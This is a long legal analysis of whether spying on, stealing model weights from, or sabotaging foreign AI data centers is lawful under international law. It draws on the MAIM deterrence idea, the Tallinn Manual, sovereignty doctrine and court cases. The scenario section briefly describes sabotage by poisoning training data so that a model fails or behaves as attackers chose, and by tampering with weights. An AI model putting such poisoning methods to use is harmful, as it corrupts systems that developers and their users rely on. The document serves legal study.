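# Legality of spying on and sabotaging foreign AI facilities under international law

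## The acts in question and the rules that apply to them

No treaty deals specifically with spying on or sabotaging AI facilities. These facilities are the data centers and laboratories where companies and governments train or run advanced AI models, along with the power and cooling plants that support them. Whether a state may photograph, steal from or bomb one abroad therefore depends on general rules about how states must treat one another. Governments and courts developed most of those rules with soldiers, ships and embassies in mind, and lawyers now have to apply them to software and chips.

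### Why a state might act

A government may spy on a foreign AI facility to learn how far a rival has come, or to obtain a model without paying to train it. A graver motive is to stop a rival from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that built it first could develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten the rivals, they expect the rivals to stop the project before it finishes. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

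Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder begins with espionage, such as breaking into a developer's internal messages or its employees' phones. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker tampers with the training data or the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. They compare this step to Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. The ladder then moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to strikes on data centers, which they consider probably unnecessary, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

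MAIM's proponents present it as both a description of the current situation and a policy to maintain. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction from the policy and roughly estimates the prediction's probability, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligent AI, a 60% chance that China would then attack hard enough to set the Americans back six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together these give about 25%. The inputs are one analyst's judgments, but his reasons for doubt are relevant here. He notes that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects fall far outside the accepted norms of international conduct, whereas cyberattacks are already normal.

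MAIM is a claim about strategy, and its ladder ranks acts by how far they escalate a conflict. Legal categories do not follow the same order. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of model weights beside covert sabotage, for instance, although the owner still has a working copy and a lawyer might well class the theft as spying. Deterrence also depends on threats, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat of force as well as its use, so a government would raise a legal question just by announcing that it was ready to bomb data centers.

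Data centers have become targets in conflicts. Iran targeted two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Just Security's *Law of War Manual* page lists legal analyses of Russian and Ukrainian attacks on other data centers.

### Seven acts against one data center

Suppose a private company in State B owns a large data center and trains an advanced model there. Civilian customers and State B's government pay to use the company's models. The site resembles the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which draws about 295 megawatts, according to Help Net Security. State A is at peace with State B and is considering seven possible acts.

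- State A photographs the site from orbit. Analysts count transformers and cooling units in the images and estimate how much computing the site can support. State B loses some secrecy and nothing else.
- An intelligence officer recruits one of the company's engineers, with money or blackmail. The engineer hands over designs, passwords or test results, and the data center goes on working.
- Hackers copy the model weights remotely. They enter the company's network, find the stored weights and send a copy abroad. The original stays where it was, but whoever holds the copy can now run the model.
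- Hackers poison the training data, inserting examples that make the resulting model fail or behave in a way they chose. Research that Help Net Security describes found that the number of corrupted samples needed stays almost constant however large the training set is, which would make this a cheap form of sabotage. The machines survive; the months of training may be wasted.
- Hackers disable the cooling so that chips burn out. Racks drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and an intruder who controls the pumps and valves can stop the flow. Processors normally slow down or switch themselves off when they overheat, so this case assumes that the intruder has defeated those protections too.
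- State A fires a missile at the building. The blast destroys chips and power equipment and may kill the staff on duty.
- An agent of State A kills a leading researcher at home. The project loses knowledge that its files may not contain. Delaney includes assassination among the acts a rival might consider; the MAIM ladder has no such rung.

Physical harm matters a great deal in the law discussed below, which makes poisoned training data hard to classify. It could cause a larger financial loss than a small fire without physically damaging anything in the building.

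### Where the rules come from

States make international law mainly by concluding treaties, which bind only the states that join them, and by creating customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from consistent state practice accepted as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, is a state's belief that it acts, or objects, because the law requires it. Practice without that belief creates no rule. For example, states may tolerate one another's cyberattacks for decades without agreeing that anyone has a right to carry them out.

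Secrecy makes custom especially hard to establish here. A government that corrupts a foreign training run will normally deny it, and the victim may prefer silence to admitting that its defenses failed. No government has officially acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on what governments say publicly about how the law applies to cyber operations. Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, noted that only 37 states had published national positions by October 2026. That is less than a fifth of the UN's membership. Most of the 37 belong to the global north, and the precise legal weight of their statements remains uncertain, according to *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*, a Scottish Legal News report on a study by Kubo Macak of the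 University of Exeter. Macak argues that the statements are more than policy because they contain legal reasoning, and that governments should spell out what legal effect they intend.

States have repeatedly affirmed at the United Nations that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to their use of information technology, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*. This agreement is broad but lacks detail. When a UN working group ended five years of talks in July 2025, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that the text did not adequately reflect discussions of state responsibility and the law of armed conflict, Digital Watch reported from the final session. How the law applies to a particular act of sabotage therefore remains largely a matter of interpretation.

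The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has the most authority to interpret international law. Its judgments formally bind only the parties to the case, but governments and lawyers treat its reasoning as the best available evidence of what the law is. The most useful precedent for covert action is its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. A US reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter directly, so it decided the case under customary law, which it found also bans the use of force. But the Court can hear a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent while the Nicaragua case was under way, and neither China nor Russia has given general consent, so the Court would probably never hear a dispute among the three over a sabotaged data center.

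Scholars have tried to fill the gap. NATO's cyber defense research center in Tallinn brought together a group of legal experts after a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007, which Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, identifies as one origin of the project. The International Group of Experts' *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) set out 95 rules, with a commentary that gives the basis for each and records where the experts disagreed. Version 2.0 followed in 2017, with 154 rules and much more on peacetime operations.

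The Tallinn Manual is influential but not legally binding. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page presents it as the views of its authors, not of NATO or any state. Legal advisers from more than 35 states attended a consultation on the second version, as Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* reported, but their attendance did not amount to consent to its rules. Under the Court's Statute, the writings of scholars are only a subsidiary means of determining the law. Manuals also become outdated, a pattern Dahl traces back to a manual on naval war adopted in 1913, which new weapons and treaties overtook. Since 2021, CCDCOE has sponsored a Tallinn Manual 3.0 to revise the rules in light of what states have done and said since 2017. Xiamen Academy of International Law's *Prof. Marko MILANOVIC* (2026), a profile of one of its two general editors, described the project as ongoing in April 2026. Version 2.0 therefore remains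 the edition to consult, though many national positions are newer.

### When a state is responsible

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation it owes. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept them as customary international law. The responsible state must stop the conduct and repair the harm.

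Attribution is simple when the hackers work for State A's army or intelligence service, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their orders. It is harder when the hackers are private. International law still mainly governs relations between states, as the legal scholars Schmitt and Watts observe, so a state is not responsible when a criminal gang based there steals weights for profit, unless the gang acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The Court set a demanding standard for control in 1986. It held the United States responsible for arming and training the Nicaraguan rebels, but not for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Paying a group of hackers and supplying their tools might therefore not make State A responsible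 for everything they do to the data center.

A new American program may test these categories. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* describes a presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026, that allows vetted private companies to spy on foreign networks and to disrupt or destroy systems and data, under federal authorization and oversight. The targets are transnational criminal groups, according to *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026). If a company hit a foreign AI facility by mistake during an operation the government had approved, the United States would have difficulty disclaiming responsibility by calling the company a private actor.

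All this assumes that the victim knows who was responsible. In August 2026 the UAE's Cyber Security Council announced that it had stopped a series of attacks on aviation, energy and education, but it did not say who was behind them. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) suggests that the omission was deliberate, because accusing a state is legally difficult.

The second condition, breach, means that hostile conduct is lawful between states if it violates no international obligation, even when there is clear proof of who was behind it. State B may imprison the recruited engineer under its own criminal law, but the conviction does not establish that State A broke international law.

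Four legal concepts, in order of increasing gravity, decide most of the cases. The first is the sovereignty rule, a claimed duty not to violate another state's sovereignty even without coercion or force. States dispute whether this rule exists in cyberspace and at what point conduct violates it. The second, non-intervention, prohibits coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. The third is the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4). The fourth is armed attack, a graver use of force that gives the victim a right of self-defense under Article 51. The National draws the same hierarchy from the Nicaragua judgment. The classification affects both whether State A's conduct is unlawful and how State B may respond, since unlawful conduct does not always entitle State B to use force. Whether State A could itself claim self-defense against an AI project is a separate dispute.

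### Peace and armed conflict

Everything so far assumes peace. Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict also applies and governs how the parties fight. The rules on killing change the most. In peacetime a state may generally use lethal force only against someone who poses an imminent danger, whereas in armed conflict it may kill a lawful military target without first attempting capture, as a lecture text from AFLA (2026) explains. Killing the researcher at home is therefore unlawful in peacetime, but in war its legality depends on whether the researcher counts as a civilian and on what he or she was doing. War also adds a test for attacking the data center, which is whether the building is a military objective, meaning an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.

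The legal threshold for an armed conflict between states is low. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to any armed conflict between states that have joined them, whether or not anyone has declared war. Under the 2013 Tallinn Manual, as restated in yg.ht's *95 rules of cyber warfare*, hostilities between two states are enough, even if they consist only of cyber operations. The fighting doesn't have to be protracted or reach a minimum intensity, as it does between a government and an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross accordingly holds that a single use of armed force between states can be enough, although some scholars would exclude minor clashes. On the Red Cross view, State A's missile would start an armed conflict and would itself be governed by the law of armed conflict. It is less clear whether burning out the chips would start one, because legal experts have disagreed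 over whether Stuxnet, which also used code to cause physical damage, was enough.

Lawyers judge the resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) separately from the conduct of the fighting (*jus in bello*), so a state can comply with one set of rules while violating the other. A state that violates the UN Charter by attacking at all might still comply with *jus in bello* when it strikes a data center that qualifies as a military objective and takes due care for the people nearby. A state acting in lawful self-defense might commit a war crime by bombing a civilian laboratory, because a just cause does not expand the range of targets it may attack.

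## Spying in peacetime and the theft of model weights

Governments constantly spy on one another, and no treaty bans the practice in peacetime. Three of the seven acts State A is considering are espionage in the ordinary sense: taking the satellite photograph, recruiting the engineer and copying the weights. Each gives State A information and leaves the data center working. *The Sound of Silence* (Sander, 2019) distinguishes cyberattacks, which alter, disrupt or destroy something, from cyber espionage, which acquires information without destroying it. State A would want its theft of the weights to count as espionage, which the law treats more leniently. It could not make the same claim about poisoning training data, because that alters the data.

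### Lawful, unlawful or neither

The argument that peacetime spying is lawful usually starts from the Lotus principle, which holds that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. Since no rule forbids spying, the argument goes, states may spy. The principle comes from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The court disagreed, holding that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so Turkey was free to act unless France could show a rule against it.

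The US Defense Department has reasoned in much the same way. In a 2020 speech that CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reproduces, the department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that no treaty bans espionage and that states plainly engage in it, which in his view indicates that no customary rule prohibits it. He included spying that involves some physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory. This argument is hard to rebut, because a customary ban would need states to refrain from spying in the belief that the law required it, and few states with the means to spy refrain. But the argument only rules out a specific ban on spying, and an act of spying could still break a more general rule of international law.

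Opponents rely on another passage of the same judgment. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, quotes the Court's statement that a state may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Terry argues that hackers who copy data from a foreign server do this even from home, because the intrusion happens where the server is. He adds that the victim state's own police would often need a court order to obtain the same data, which shows that the act is governmental.

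Terry thinks an intrusion can breach sovereignty without damaging anything, just as an unauthorized flight over another country does. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, American officials said its presence violated sovereignty and international law, without alleging any harm. The African Union has since taken the same position as Terry on cyber intrusions, while several Western governments require some harmful effect. The balloon supports Terry's view less than it seems to, because aircraft are subject to their own treaty rules, and Washington could condemn the balloon without accepting a general ban on collecting information remotely. The United States told the UN in 2021 that remote operations on computers in another state's territory are not unlawful in themselves, although some might be.

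Many lawyers decline to classify peacetime espionage as either legal or illegal. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, attributes the phrase "neither legal nor illegal" to one scholar and reports that this was long the conventional wisdom. The view fits how governments behave, since they fund their own intelligence agencies while imprisoning foreign spies. In *The Legality of Espionage in Peacetime*, Najem and Aljahani (2025) write that states usually respond to a discovered spy with arrests, expulsions and diplomatic protest, not a lawsuit. They reach a similarly mixed conclusion, but base part of it on Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which restricts the UN itself, not one state's conduct toward another.

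The Lotus principle holds that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. If that is a complete account of international law, every act is either lawful or unlawful, so anyone who holds that spying is neither has to reject the principle, at least in part. Judge Bruno Simma did so in 2010, when the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. He called this reasoning outdated and suggested that the law might be deliberately neutral about some acts, tolerating them without granting a right to perform them. Espionage is plausibly one of these acts. This would make little difference in court, since a victim who cannot identify a broken rule loses either way.

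Some lawyers concede that spying conflicts with general rules, such as respect for territory, but claim that custom makes an exception for it. The Leiden paper argues against that claim, starting from the Nicaragua case, in which the Court treated conduct contrary to an established rule as a breach unless the state openly claimed an exception and other states shared the claim. Spies act in secret, so other states have no chance to accept or reject what they do. A leak changes little unless the exposed government admits the operation and defends it as lawful, and most governments will neither confirm nor deny it. The paper acknowledges that some states admitted to spying after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013, but argues that those admissions were too scattered to establish a rule.

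Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the first two editions of the Tallinn Manual, draws a different conclusion from the same record. In a passage quoted in the Leiden paper, he argues that stealing data is so common, and legal condemnation of it so muted, that he considers it implausible that these operations violate sovereignty. The Leiden paper responds with a test from the International Law Commission, under which a state's silence counts as acceptance only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A victim that never discovered the theft was not able to react.

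That reply works for undetected spying but not for the many intrusions that victims have discovered and publicized. Sander's evidence gives a better reason to doubt that silence implies legality. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, the malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, but neither called it a breach of international law. If a victim's silence about the law made conduct lawful, WannaCry would have been lawful, and hardly anyone argues that. Governments seem to avoid legal language for reasons that have little to do with whether the act was legal, such as wanting to keep their own options open.

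### Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 adopts a compromise in Rule 32, under which peacetime cyber espionage by a state does not violate international law as such, but the method used might. It defines cyber espionage as any act that uses cyber capabilities, secretly or under false pretenses, to gather or try to gather information. The rule covers only states. Jensen describes the rule's tone as almost apologetic, since it stops short of stating that international law permits the practice.

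The experts disagreed about how the rule applies in two situations similar to the theft of weights. In one, hackers abroad copy data over a network. Most of the experts thought that this broke no rule of international law, but a few thought that a theft could be severe enough to be unlawful.

The other was what intelligence agencies call close access, in which someone inside the target state plugs a USB drive into a government computer and copies its contents. None of the experts thought the copying itself unlawful, but a majority thought the operation violated the state's sovereignty. In their view, a method that would be unlawful for any other purpose is unlawful for spying too. The rest regarded espionage as an exception to the sovereignty rule. This is the customary exception that the Leiden paper rejects, and it is weak here too, because the states that benefit from it rarely claim it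 in public.

The manual also covers honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a file that looks valuable, that lures intruders so the defender can study them. All the experts considered honeypots lawful, and most also accepted decoys containing malicious software that runs on the thief's own system. On the majority view, State B's government could therefore store a fake set of model weights that sabotages the thief's system. A private company that did this on its own initiative would be subject mainly to domestic computer crime laws.

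### Rules that limit how a state may spy

Terry argued in *The Riddle of the Sands* (2020) that it is unhelpful to ask whether peacetime espionage is lawful in itself. Rule 32 leads to much the same conclusion. It is more useful to ask whether State A's particular method breaks a rule that exists for some other reason, since several such rules are far better settled than any law on espionage.

Diplomatic law has the strictest rules on peacetime spying. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, diplomats may find out about conditions in the host country only by lawful means, must respect its laws, and may not use the embassy for purposes incompatible with a diplomatic mission's functions. Intelligence officers often work under diplomatic cover, and one who recruits an engineer while posing as a trade attaché breaches the convention. A team that hacks a data center from the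 embassy also breaches it, since the Tallinn experts agreed that a diplomatic mission may not serve as a base for cyber espionage. Officers with diplomatic status are immune from arrest, but a host state that suspects diplomats of spying can expel them or break off relations. The International Court of Justice explained this in 1980 in the case about the American hostages in Tehran, where it found that alleged spying did not entitle Iran to let militants hold the embassy.

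The convention also protects an embassy's archives and correspondence, wherever they are. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that all states, not only the host, must respect an embassy's archives. Suppose a third country's embassy in State B keeps its files in a shared data center, on the servers next to the model weights. State A could then break international law by copying the embassy's files, yet break no rule by copying the more valuable weights.

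Whether a surveillance flight is lawful depends on where the aircraft is. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognizes each state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory, and military and other government aircraft need permission to enter. A foreign government's drone that photographs an AI facility's cooling units from 200 meters up without permission is therefore unlawful, even if a satellite has already taken the same picture. In 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside Soviet airspace. In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan island, outside China's territorial airspace, and the United States maintained that the plane had a right to be there. Najem and Aljahani cite both incidents as evidence of how intelligence flights strain relations between states, but the two cases are very different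 legally.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each coastal state a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. Foreign ships may pass through it if their passage is innocent, which it is not if they collect information to the detriment of the coastal state's defense or security. The coastal state may then act to stop the passage and may order a warship to leave. Farther out, a ship can generally listen to any signals that reach it, although China and some other states object to military surveillance in the 200-mile zone where they control economic resources.

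States have almost completely accepted observation from orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows every state to use outer space and forbids any state from claiming sovereignty over it. The Soviet Union protested against American reconnaissance satellites in the early 1960s but dropped the objection once it had its own. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on remote sensing that do not require the consent of the country observed, though they concern natural resources, land use and the environment. Some arms control treaties go further and forbid interference with monitoring satellites. Governments have never agreed on how high airspace extends, but satellites fly well above any boundary that states have seriously proposed.

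Privacy is the most uncertain limit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence, and it obliges each state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as two conditions that must both hold, which would leave most foreigners abroad unprotected. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, treats either condition as enough. The Tallinn experts agreed that customary human rights law applies abroad where a state has power or effective control, but most of them thought the control had to be physical, and hackers who read an engineer's email from another continent lack physical control.

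The European Court of Human Rights took a broader approach in 2023, in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*. It held that when British agencies intercepted and searched the messages of people living abroad, the interference took place in Britain and so fell within British jurisdiction. The ruling is important for European intelligence services but does not bind the United States or China. In any case, the right to privacy protects people, so it could cover the engineer's phone, or customers' conversations with a model if hackers took those too, but the weights are not anyone's private correspondence.

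### Timor-Leste v. Australia

The International Court of Justice has not ruled on whether peacetime espionage is lawful in general. It came close in a dispute between Australia and Timor-Leste. According to ILA Reporter's *Timor-Leste withdraws ICJ proceedings against Australia* (2015), Timor-Leste had begun an arbitration to challenge a treaty between the two countries after allegations that Australia spied on the Timorese cabinet during negotiations over undersea oil and gas. On December 3, 2013, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers and seized documents and data. Timor-Leste asked the Court to declare that the seizure violated its sovereignty and property rights, and to order Australia to return the material, destroy every copy and formally apologize.

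The ICJ's only substantive decision in *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* was an interim order of March 3, 2014. At that stage Timor-Leste had to show only that its rights were plausible and that Australia might harm them irreparably before a final judgment. The Court found it plausible that a state engaged in arbitration or negotiations has a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers without interference from the other side. It suggested that this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states, since parties settling a dispute peacefully should be on equal terms.

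Australia's attorney-general had promised in writing that nobody working on the arbitration would see the material. The Court presumed that Australia would keep the promise but noted that it still allowed the material to be used for national security purposes, and that the contents might leak as a result. By twelve votes to four, it ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to ensure that nobody used them to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. By fifteen votes to one, it ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the dispute.

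The Court expressly left open whether Australia had acted unlawfully. It also left open whether states have a general right to keep their papers secret, which Australia denied. The alleged bugging of the cabinet was not part of the case. Australia returned the documents on May 12, 2015, and the case ended the next month at Timor-Leste's request, without a ruling on either question. Australian Government's *Timor-Leste* (2015), a ministerial statement, emphasizes that Australia did not acknowledge any violation by returning the documents. Timor-Leste resumed the arbitration over the treaty but withdrew it in 2017 when the two governments agreed to negotiate a new maritime boundary, so the arbitrators did not rule on the spying either.

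The order supports a narrower conclusion than the one sometimes drawn from it, that the Court would condemn espionage. If State A and State B were negotiating limits on AI, State B could cite the order against the theft of its legal advice or, with more difficulty, its negotiating instructions. The order does not obviously cover a company's model weights, because its reasoning depends on equality between parties settling a dispute.

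### Trade secrets and the commercial exception

The weights belong to a company that sells access to its model, so State B might look to trade law for a remedy. The most relevant provision, Article 39 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), requires members to ensure that people and companies can prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secret information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Model weights that a developer keeps on restricted servers would normally qualify.

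On its natural reading, Article 39 of TRIPS requires a state to give trade secret owners, including foreign ones, a legal remedy within its own system. It does not mention a government's own intelligence operations abroad. CCDCOE reports no international consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets against spying by a foreign state. Malawer (2015), in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, favored using the WTO but acknowledged that an effective remedy would require a creative reading of the agreement. *Adjudicating Cyber Espionage Cases through the World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement System* argues that the WTO may not be the best forum unless its members amend TRIPS or negotiate a new agreement on espionage.

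Article 39 is more useful after the theft. If a company in State A sells a service built on weights it knows to be stolen, the owner can sue there, and a refusal to hear the claim would be hard to reconcile with State A's duty to provide a remedy. But a court in State A may be reluctant to find that its own intelligence service supplied the weights. State A could also invoke the agreement's exception for essential security interests, though that defense would be awkward for a government that denied any part in the theft. If the owner sued State A in State B's courts, State A could invoke the rule that states are immune from suit abroad. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling argues, in a report cited by CCDCOE, that economic espionage resembles commercial activity and should lose that immunity. CCDCOE regards the point as unsettled.

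Governments have come closer to agreement in political statements. In September 2015, the United States and China pledged not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Two months later, leaders of the G20 group of major economies affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. Neither text is a treaty, and "should" normally signals a political commitment. A UN expert group that also reported in 2015 left economic espionage off its list of norms for responsible state behavior. In its 2011 cyber strategy, the US government spoke of building an environment in which states would recognize the theft of intellectual property as unlawful, which suggests that they did not yet do so. CCDCOE concludes that no ban has become customary law, and the Tallinn experts saw no legal difference between economic espionage and any other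 kind. Others disagree, including Russell Buchan, a scholar of espionage law.

Both 2015 statements condemn theft only when its purpose is to give companies a competitive advantage. They don't cover spying for national security, which the United States has long insisted on treating separately. That distinction is workable for a paint formula or the plans of a warship, but it is close to useless for an advanced AI model, because the same weights can answer customers' questions, write software for a bank and help a military find weaknesses in foreign networks. State A's defense ministry could copy the weights to learn what State B's armed forces may soon be able to do, then give them to a domestic company a month later. To prove a breach of the 2015 commitments, State B would need evidence of what State A intended at the time of the theft, and State A could nearly always name a plausible security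 purpose.

### Whether copying weights takes more than knowledge

State B might instead argue that model weights are not ordinary secrets. Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine learns how it works but still needs the alloys, machine tools and years of practice to build one. With stolen weights and enough suitable chips, a thief can run the model almost at once, without repeating the months of training that State B's company paid for. On this view, State A has taken a working capability, and rules that developed around the theft of knowledge should not excuse that.

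The closest support comes from the few Tallinn experts who thought that copying data could be severe enough to be unlawful. Copying the weights of a model with major military uses would be a strong test of that opinion. State B could also cite the Timor-Leste order, in which the Court observed that a breach of confidentiality may be impossible to repair. Unlike returning a stolen engine, returning a stolen file may not restore the owner's position, because the state that took it may have kept copies and nobody can verify that it has deleted them.

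These points explain the harm well, but they don't show that State A has broken a rule. The severity test had only a handful of supporters, and state practice sets no threshold for it. States also haven't usually graded espionage by the value of what the spy took. After Soviet agents copied central parts of the atomic bomb's design in the 1940s, Britain prosecuted Klaus Fuchs and the United States prosecuted the Rosenbergs, but neither country accused the Soviet Union of breaking a rule against espionage. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium before it could build a bomb.

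Stolen software is a closer comparison to stolen model weights. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. As with model weights, anyone who had a copy could use them, and the makers of the WannaCry ransomware used one within weeks. But governments mostly protested the WannaCry attack rather than the theft, and nobody has publicly proved who took the tools, so the episode provides little evidence of how states would judge a theft by another state.

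The comparison with a stolen engine is also weakened because State B's company still has its model and can serve every customer it had before. It has lost exclusivity, as the owner of any stolen trade secret does. State A needs many chips to run the model widely, and its advantage fades as newer models appear. The claim that weights are different is better as a reason for states to agree on a new rule than as a description of the present one. If State A later used the copied model to attack State B's power grid, the law would judge that attack by its own effects, whether or not the theft had been lawful.

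### The image, the engineer and the copied weights

Taking the satellite image is lawful on every view, including Terry's, because State A exercises no power on State B's territory by photographing it from orbit. State A may also buy the image from a commercial company. State B has no legal ground for complaint, though it can hide its cooling units under a roof.

Recruiting the engineer is harder to classify because the answer depends on the details. If an officer enters State B under a false name, meets the engineer and has her copy files onto a USB drive, most of the Tallinn experts would probably find a violation of sovereignty, since the facts match their close-access example except that the computer is privately owned. Using diplomatic cover would also breach the Vienna Convention. State A can avoid sending an officer into State B by approaching her at a conference on its own soil and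 sending her home with instructions. But the law treats someone who acts on a state's instructions as acting for that state, so her use of the USB drive could itself be State A's conduct on State B's territory. If she only describes what she remembers while in State A's capital, it is difficult to name any rule of international law that State A has broken, although she may still go to prison when she returns home.

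Copying weights over the internet would probably not be a violation under the majority view among the Tallinn experts, but would probably breach sovereignty under Terry's view. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, written to train and guide lawyers, describes a similar case in which hackers run a long campaign against several high-tech companies to obtain their trade secrets. The companies in that scenario have their headquarters in the victim state, but AI developers often keep copies of their weights on servers in several countries. Terry's reasoning depends on where the server is, so if hackers took the copy in State C, the claim would belong to State C, which might not care much about the theft, and not to State B, whose company trained the model.

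What the intruders do inside the network can matter more than copying the weights. Hackers commonly delete logs to avoid detection, and they may leave a hidden way back in. If they corrupt files or crash servers, they cross Sander's line between acquiring information and damaging a system, and State A can no longer describe the whole operation as espionage.

### Spies caught in wartime

In wartime, the Hague Regulations of 1907 permit the methods needed to obtain information about the enemy, so a state does not break the law by sending a spy. The enemy may still punish a spy it catches, after a trial. People who argue that peacetime spying is lawful sometimes point to this arrangement.

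Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a member of the armed forces captured while spying has no right to be treated as a prisoner of war. Spying here means gathering information secretly or under false pretenses in territory the enemy controls. A soldier who collects information in uniform is not a spy, and one who rejoins his own forces before capture may not be punished for earlier spying. The 2013 Tallinn Manual applies the same approach to cyber espionage. A military hacker who copies the weights from a base in State A is therefore not a spy, but a colleague who slips into State B in civilian clothes to plug in a drive is. The engineer, as a civilian in her own country, would face State B's ordinary criminal courts. If State B's army were occupying the area where an agent of State A lived and worked, the Fourth Geneva Convention would allow it to impose the death penalty for espionage,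 but only if the agent was an adult and local law provided for that penalty before the occupation.

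## Sovereignty and intrusion into another state's networks and buildings

Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual, peacetime cyber espionage is unlawful only if its method is unlawful. The rule most likely to make the method unlawful is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, its supreme authority within its own territory. Governments all accept that states have sovereignty, but they disagree about whether a state breaks international law by entering another state's networks without force or coercion.

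The disagreement over whether sovereignty is a rule matters because, as Schmitt and Vihul argue in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, the vast majority of states' hostile cyber operations raise only the question of sovereignty. If sovereignty is not a rule, one state could do a great deal inside another's data center without breaking any general rule of international law.

### A rule, or a principle behind other rules

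The British government is the best-known opponent of a sovereignty rule for cyberspace. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, its attorney general, Wright (2018), called sovereignty fundamental to the international system but did not think it yet supported a ban on cyber activity broader than the ban on coercive intervention. He concluded that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law."

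Gary Corn, then the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, had made a fuller case the year before. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) quote it at length in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. Corn and Taylor saw sovereignty as a principle that underlies binding rules, such as the ban on force, but not as a rule itself. They pointed out that states apply it very differently in orbit, in the air and at sea. They concluded that states still had to decide what sovereignty requires in cyberspace.

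Schmitt and Vihul reply that all these regimes start from the same rule, that a state's territory is inviolable, and then make exceptions to it. Ships may pass through coastal waters because states agreed to an exception, and satellites may fly overhead because a treaty keeps outer space free of sovereign claims. They give the example of a Russian military aircraft that briefly cuts across a corner of Estonian airspace. States treat such a flight as a violation even though they don't consider it a use of force or coercion, and Schmitt and Vihul think only sovereignty can explain why.

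In several judgments, the International Court of Justice has treated a violation of sovereignty as a breach of international law in itself. In 1949 the Court found that British warships had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters. In 2015 it found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican land, and it saw no need to decide whether Nicaragua had also used force. The 1986 Nicaragua judgment treated American flights over Nicaragua as a breach of sovereignty, separate from the breach of the rule against intervention.

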